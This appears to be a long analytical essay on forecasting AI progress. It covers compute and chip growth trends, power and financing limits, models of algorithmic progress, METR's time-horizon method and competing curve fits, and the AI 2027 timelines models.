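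According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5e26 FLOP. At the same growth rate, the largest run in mid-2030 would use about 1.6e30 FLOP. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which would put the 2030 run between 5e29 and 4e30 FLOP.

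One of the several trends behind this growth, longer training runs, will probably end soon. Developers have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027 and thinks longer ones would make little economic sense. If run length stops growing in mid-2027 and developers don't compensate with more chips, compute growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year and the 2030 forecast drops to 5.7e29 FLOP.

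Total AI computing capacity is growing more slowly. The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The following October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

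Like the newer estimate, the older one is a trend fitted to quarterly sales, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The main difference is the start date. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had created, and a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out that boom. The newer figure lies outside the older estimate's 90% interval, which *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives as six to eight months, but that interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which years to include in the trend.

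| What is counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 5 months |
| Training compute, frontier AI models in general | Estimate from 2024 | 4x | 6 months |
| AI chips from all major designers | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |
| AI chips from all major designers | 2023 only | 6x | 5 months |
| AI chips from all major designers | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
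| Nvidia chips only | Since 2019 | 2.3x | 10 months |

The Nvidia figure, also from Epoch AI, differs from the others in both the chips it covers and its start date. The quarterly data behind the seven-month estimate make it possible to separate the effects of these differences. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, the computing power of the Nvidia chips sold grew 2.4-fold, a doubling time of about nine months, while that of all the chips in the data grew 3.5-fold, a doubling time of about seven months. But the data contain no chips from AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024, although AMD and Amazon already had AI chips by then. Growth was 2.6-fold for Nvidia and Google chips alone, so some of the 3.5-fold growth may come from chips that were missing from the earlier data.

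By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Five years of growth at 3.3-fold a year would bring the total to 7.8 billion, and at 2.5-fold a year to 2 billion. Finding enough electricity for either looks difficult. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, its historical rate, the higher forecast would require about 2,500 gigawatts in 2030, twice the generating capacity of the United States, and the lower one about 640 gigawatts.

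### Adding up physical limits

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Power would allow 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, chip production 1e29 to 5e30, and training data 6e28 to 2e32. Latency would allow 3e30 to 1e32, because training steps must happen in sequence and each takes a minimum time. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP was likely feasible and that power would probably run short first.

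The power estimate starts from 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States, which grows 15% a year to reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Uses other than AI take 60 gigawatts of that. If the largest AI company gets a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devotes 80% of its share to one training run, the run has 8 gigawatts available. Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP by comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. The larger run requires 5,000 times the compute, but better chips, lower numerical precision and longer training reduce the power needed per unit of compute by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 6 gigawatts, just within the 8 available.

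Construction time also limits compute growth. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors who are unsure of their returns will expand in steps, waiting to see what each system earns before they pay for the next. The wait gets longer as the systems get larger. A laboratory can rent $30 million of chips almost at once, but a data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years to build, and $300 billion of compute would require new chip factories that take four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer waits moved the projected date to about 2035.

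Known building plans also point to slower growth at the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the record holder was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents. The trend would give a site of about 6 million by January 2028, whereas Meta expects to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by then. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, so a larger rival would probably have to be under construction already. (xAI did build the first Colossus in 122 days.)

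### What investors can pay for

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The large cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more computing power every year. Together, these rates multiply the computing power bought by 2.5 each year, which matches the growth in chip sales since 2024. Sustaining that growth until 2030 would require investment to reach about $8 trillion a year by then.

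If investment stays at $1 trillion instead, sales grow only as fast as chips improve. If buyers added 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and add 2.5 times as many in 2026, and sales then grow by 49% a year, total capacity reaches about 450 million by the end of 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. This is more than twenty times the 2025 level but less than a quarter of what the nine-month trend implies.

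Individual laboratories can outgrow the industry for a while. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI compute and kept up this pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

Opinions differ on how soon money will run short. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines almost $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's data centres and chips, under a plan announced when the company's revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders were willing to take some of the risk themselves, charging 5.75% on most of the chip debt that Broadcom supported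 and 8.5% on the part it did not. However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

The Information, a technology news outlet, calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost nearly $7 trillion to meet. Spread over five years, though, that is about $1.4 trillion a year, not far above current spending. With the efficiency gains assumed earlier, 156 gigawatts would power about 480 million H100 equivalents, close to the forecast under constant investment.

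| Method | Assumption | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training trend | Fivefold growth a year | Largest run of 1.6e30 FLOP |
| Training trend, limited run length | Fivefold growth, then 3.6-fold from mid-2027 | Largest run of 5.7e29 FLOP |
| Physical limits, 2024 analysis | Planned growth in power and chip supply | Largest run of 2e29 FLOP |
| Chip sales since 2022 | 3.3-fold growth a year | 7.8 billion H100 equivalents |
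| Chip sales since 2024 | 2.5-fold growth a year | 2 billion H100 equivalents |
| Power | 156 gigawatts, all for AI | 480 million H100 equivalents |
| Finance | $1 trillion a year | 450 million H100 equivalents |

### Two earlier forecasts against the record

The 2024 analysis assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024, this implies a run of 1.6e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and 6.4e26 a year later. Grok 4 used three times the compute projected for mid-2025. But in July 2026 it was still the largest known run, slightly below the projection for mid-2026. Companies now disclose little about their training, so larger runs may exist. Another explanation, from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that developers found other ways to improve their models and put much of their compute into experiments.

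The same Epoch AI analysis was too pessimistic about power. Its central estimate was that the largest American AI company would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast is for more than 10 in 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, OpenAI will reach Epoch AI's estimate about three years early.

The construction forecast from September 2025 hasn't done well so far either. It predicted that growth in laboratories' compute, then about 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, would soon slow. One of its examples of a long wait was Hyperion, then due in late 2029 or 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since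 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 could still prove right.

### When algorithms depend on compute

How much a slowdown would matter for capability depends on where better algorithms come from. In November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, proposed a model in which they come from experiments that need compute. It has two equations:

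Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, as measured by the research organisation METR. C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so AC is effective compute. The second equation is Jones's, with the compute used for experiments, E, in place of researchers. Because the model includes no researchers, human or AI, it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

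Jones's result for a growing number of researchers also applies to experimental compute. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate g, algorithmic progress settles at the rate (λ/β)g. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes months, because compute is growing so quickly.

Now let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The horizon grows at γ times the combined growth of training compute and algorithms. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then

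growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. In this model that is possible only if γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, growth in capability is proportional to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of capability.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon nearly three times as long. This is reasonable support for a constant γ, but the evidence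 comes from only two families, and the curve flattens somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. When they let γ decline as compute increases, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

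### When algorithms improve regardless

The historical data fit equally well with a model in which algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of compute, since the time horizon would still have grown exponentially. The two models' forecasts differ only once compute growth changes.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. With γ at 0.454 and compute growing fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.9 months, close to METR's figure of seven. If compute growth then fell to twofold a year, its rate on a logarithmic scale would halve.

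| | No slowdown | Slowdown, algorithms depend on compute | Slowdown, algorithms independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth per year | 4x | 2x | 2x |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 3.5x | 1.9x | 3.5x |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 6.9 months | 13.9 months | 9.4 months |
| Time to a hundredfold longer horizon | 3.8 years | 7.7 years | 5.2 years |

The same slowdown delays the hundredfold gain by almost four years in one calculation and by 1.4 years in the other. The difference would be larger if compute stopped growing altogether. The horizon would then keep doubling about every 15 months if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, but its growth rate would fall towards zero if algorithmic progress did depend on it.

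Algorithmic progress is unlikely to be completely independent of compute, given how much compute laboratories devote to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also note that it has historically depended on more compute. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The estimate of algorithmic progress is a bigger problem, because its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. At the upper end, algorithms account for most of the growth, so whether they depend on compute matters even more.

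### Whether researchers can replace compute

In the slowdown model, more or better researchers cannot make up for missing compute. Parker Whitfill had tested that assumption a few months earlier with Cheryl Wu in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. This elasticity matters most if AI can do the work of researchers, because labour could then multiply while the number of chips stayed the same.

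Suppose compute and labour start out equally important and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers with no extra compute. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, the laboratory's effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort can't double, however many researchers are added, and if it is zero, research effort doesn't rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each they estimated the number of employees, wages, the price of compute and the amount of research compute. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest combination of compute and labour for the research they want to do, which implies

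ln(compute / labour) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The regression gives an elasticity σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so by this measure companies substitute compute for labour easily.

An alternative version counts experiments rather than raw compute. Near-frontier experiments need more compute as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments a company could run. This adds training compute to the regression as a variable. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all.

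The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company buys six times as much research compute per employee. The elasticity measured in raw compute is then about 2.6, which is a large response to the lower price. But suppose the frontier model has also become six times larger. Each near-frontier experiment now costs three times as much as before, yet the company runs just as many per employee, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero. We can't tell which measure is right from the purchases alone, because that depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

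The data on research compute, which matter most for this question, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one news report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker assumes in one check that experiments use nine times as much compute as training. Different definitions may explain part of the contradiction. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time would.

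The fixed ratio creates a further problem for the version based on experiments. Research compute is always a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the regression. This helps explain why that version fits the data almost perfectly. It also means that adding training compute could change the estimate even if raw compute were the right measure, contrary to one of Whitfill and Wu's arguments.

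Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. The estimates based on experiments do stay near or below zero, but the elasticity for raw compute falls to 1.49 when the data is restricted to 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. An elasticity below 1 means compute would eventually become a bottleneck.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Davidson says he doesn't find the bottleneck objection convincing. Whitfill and Wu's framework is compatible with that view even if experiments are the right measure, because AI that became better at predicting large-scale results from small tests could run more useful experiments on the same chips.

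The effect of a slowdown in compute growth also depends on how research compute is measured. If the measure is the number of near-frontier experiments, and research and training compute slow down together, that number stays the same and algorithms can keep improving at their old pace. This corresponds to the 1.4-year delay in the earlier calculation, not the four-year one, even though this version makes compute a strict bottleneck for automated research. If the measure is raw compute, a slowdown reduces research effort unless laboratories add enough human or AI researchers to compensate.

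## Fitting different curves to AI time horizons

The slowdown forecasts were based on METR's time horizon as a measure of capability, and many other forecasters extend its trend. METR fits a curve to each AI system's test results, showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads the system's horizon off that curve. Forecasters then fit a trend through the horizons of successive systems. Changing the success-rate curve moves a horizon by up to about a factor of two, equivalent to several months of progress, while changing the type of trend can change the forecast from exponential growth to a plateau.

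### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's test consists of about 230 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to at most 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no such times, it uses an estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these professionals to a new hire or freelancer, because people who already know a project would finish sooner.

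Each AI system attempts each task several times. METR then assumes that the probability of success, p, follows a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success equal (h/t)^β, so they are even when a task is as long as the horizon. A program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that a few families don't dominate the fit.

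The same two numbers give the horizon at any other success rate. Success 80% of the time means odds of four to one, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. With that β, the curve's predicted chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

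A task may be much easier or harder for AI than its length suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve averages over these differences, so a horizon depends on which tasks METR includes.

### Other curves through the same results

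In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR then looked for other choices that might affect the estimates as much.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the curve for long tasks. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

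METR tried about a dozen alternatives. Some limited the maximum success rate to 99.5% or used a curve that allows more failures on easy tasks. Others used no formula and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one. The choice of method affected less capable systems less, because the test contained more tasks that were too hard for them.

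METR used cross-validation to find out which curve predicts best. It removed one family of tasks from a system's results, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted how the system would do on the missing family. It repeated this for every family and every system. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, since the remaining data would still have included near-copies of them.

A logistic curve with the same slope for all AI systems had the lowest prediction error. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. Based on METR's published figures, the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the headline estimate. It also makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the model assumes that the 80% horizon cannot grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

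Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed a different assumption, that tasks become harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take humans. His curve of difficulty against human time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement in AI than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both involve the same number of doublings. His horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

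This correction makes recent progress look more impressive. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Leading systems therefore took 21 months to cross most of the flat stretch, and then covered the harder stretch faster.

### The effect of the tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or accidentally. When METR excluded these tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other systems changed by no more than 10%.

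The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. These few tasks changed the estimate by more than most alternative curves did. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of problem.

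METR therefore considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, Lee reports. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its own task families, tasks and attempts. This accounts for chance variation among similar tasks, but it can't show how AI would do on kinds of work that the test leaves out.

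The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures, since an unusually high measurement is more likely to be an overestimate. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. With this correction and only private tasks, the ordinary logistic curve gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

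Such errors affect the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months. The trend would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

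### Exponential growth or a plateau

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date, which assumes exponential growth. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, estimated a doubling time of seven months, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 was only 4.3 months.

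Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau equally well. A single sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, closely fitted the time horizons of the 15 leading systems from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025.

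They also proposed a model with a mechanism. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is base capability, r is reasoning capability, and d is the release date. Both b and r follow sigmoids, and r applies only to systems with reasoning switched on. In the fitted model, b passes its inflection point in November 2024 and r in June 2026.

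Ge and colleagues showed that a product of several S-curves can keep growing rapidly as long as some of the technologies have yet to mature, so past exponential growth is compatible with a coming plateau. Their forecast assumes no new advance comparable to reasoning, while METR's extrapolation implicitly assumes either that one will come or that existing methods can keep improving. Slower compute growth could also slow the trend, even if no technology had reached its limit. The AI Futures Project's models, by contrast, allow the doubling time to shrink.

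### Why the fit cannot decide

The single sigmoid has the lowest mean squared error, at 27, compared with 204 for the model with two technologies and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted the single sigmoid by minimising exactly this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

The way error is measured also determines how much each system affects the score. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% is an error of 15 minutes, or 225 when squared. Missing a 4-minute horizon by half is an error of 2 minutes, or 4 when squared. A score based on squared error in minutes therefore depends mostly on a few systems from 2025 and hardly at all on those from the preceding six years. On a logarithmic scale, a 50% error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5.

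All of these scores are also in-sample, meaning they test each curve on the data used to fit it. Extra parameters make a close fit easier, and the single sigmoid has three while the exponential has two. With only 15 systems, Ge and colleagues had little data to hold back for testing.

Even perfect data from the early years could not determine a sigmoid's ceiling. A sigmoid with ceiling γ, midpoint m and steepness k is γ/(1 + e^(−k(d−m))). Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly γe^(k(d−m)), an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves those early values almost unchanged. Only data from around the bend can distinguish a low ceiling from a high one, and METR rejected the sigmoid because it saw no bend. Ge and colleagues saw one in the systems of 2025. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth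 might continue.

### The forecasts against later results

The single sigmoid proved too low almost immediately. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was June 2025 in this fit. Around that date, METR's horizons for the leading systems were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The ceiling was therefore between three and four hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon above that ceiling in December 2025, after Ge and colleagues' data ended but before their paper came out.

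The table compares METR's later results with two exponential trends, both starting from GPT-5. (METR measured GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on its older task set.)

| AI system | METR's result published | 50% horizon | Trend, 7-month doubling | Trend, 4.3-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.6 hours |
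| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | About 6 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4.3 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours | 5.6 hours | 9.7 hours |

METR's original trend from 2025, which had a seven-month doubling time, predicted much less progress than occurred, and even the faster trend underestimated the last two systems. The confidence intervals are wide, but the lower end for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above both the seven-month trend and the sigmoid's ceiling. Continued growth has therefore been a better forecast than the sigmoid.

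The model with two technologies is harder to judge. Until early July 2026, its forecast stays close to METR's original trend, which gives a horizon of about six hours for June. The contribution of reasoning can at most double after its inflection point. If base models had largely stopped improving by then, as the fitted curve suggests, the horizon would level off at about 12 hours. Mythos Preview had already passed this in May, but its horizon was at the limit of what METR could measure.

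METR released a new version of its trend on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks that a computer can check. The systems did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

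A separate METR investigation supports the same conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That rate covers a whole year, so a slowdown in the last few months could be hard to see.

### Horizons on real research work

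OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well its agents perform on real research at the company. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can convert these four numbers into rough horizons if we treat each task's length as the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. The results depend on whether March and October each get their own slope or both use the average of the two slopes.

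| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6x |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4.1x |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1x |

With either method, the 50% horizon doubles every 3.5 to 5 months. The horizon itself is far below METR's, which would be expected if real research is messier than automatically scored tests. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust their agents more probably give them harder work.

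The 80% horizon is much less certain, because the formula has to extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. This uncertainty affects an argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google, whereas Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours on METR's tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. The calculation with separate slopes supports this finding, while the one with a shared slope shows reliability keeping pace. A shared slope predicted best on METR's tasks, but nobody has shown that it does on OpenAI's.

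### Whether METR can still measure the best systems

In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even its enlarged task set "nearly saturated". In May it added Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only the tasks that a system fails set an upper limit on its estimated horizon. With few failures left, small differences in the data can move the estimate by many hours.

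In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that METR had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure only at 50% success, and that the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. He was right about the 80% horizon, which for Mythos Preview was well within the range of the tasks. Horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

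The longer tasks that METR added in November extend the range it can measure, but they haven't removed the problem. In its account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Some forecasters estimate horizons indirectly, from scores on a general capability index. Among the systems METR had tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch AI's index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available systems. This assumes that the relationship between index points and horizons still holds for horizons too long to measure with METR's older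 tasks.

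## From the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model

To turn the time horizon trend into a date for automated AI research, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon that research requires and how much AI speeds up its own development in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has built two models that do this. It published the first in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, and replaced it that December. The group also estimated how much each change moved the forecast, so we can roughly separate the effect of new equations from that of new data.

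According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The scenario's date was therefore no longer his median, but he still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

### The AI 2027 models

The timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Working alone, this AI would match a company with 30 copies of each of its programmers, each as good as its best programmer and working 30 times as fast.

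The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months, and stopped at the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, set that horizon at ten years of work, while the other set it at a month and a half.

The method gave about 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after t months is

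H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T)^(−k), where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

H₀ is the starting horizon. The expression in brackets reaches zero after T/α months, when the horizon becomes infinite. With the model's values, this takes 45 months. The times below assume 2,000 working hours a year and no help from AI.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
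|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differed by a factor of 80, which moves the date by more than two years under exponential growth but by less than eight months under superexponential growth.

The model then shortened these times to account for AI's help with research. In the model, AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by about 10%, and this effect grew until the superhuman coder arrived. Because the adjustment applied to both curves, even the curve labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

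The other method, called benchmarks and gaps, started with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses. It then added the time AI would need to reach a lower time-horizon threshold and to close several remaining gaps, such as handling larger software projects. Before any speed-up from AI, the central estimates were about 18 months for the horizon step and 24 for the gaps.

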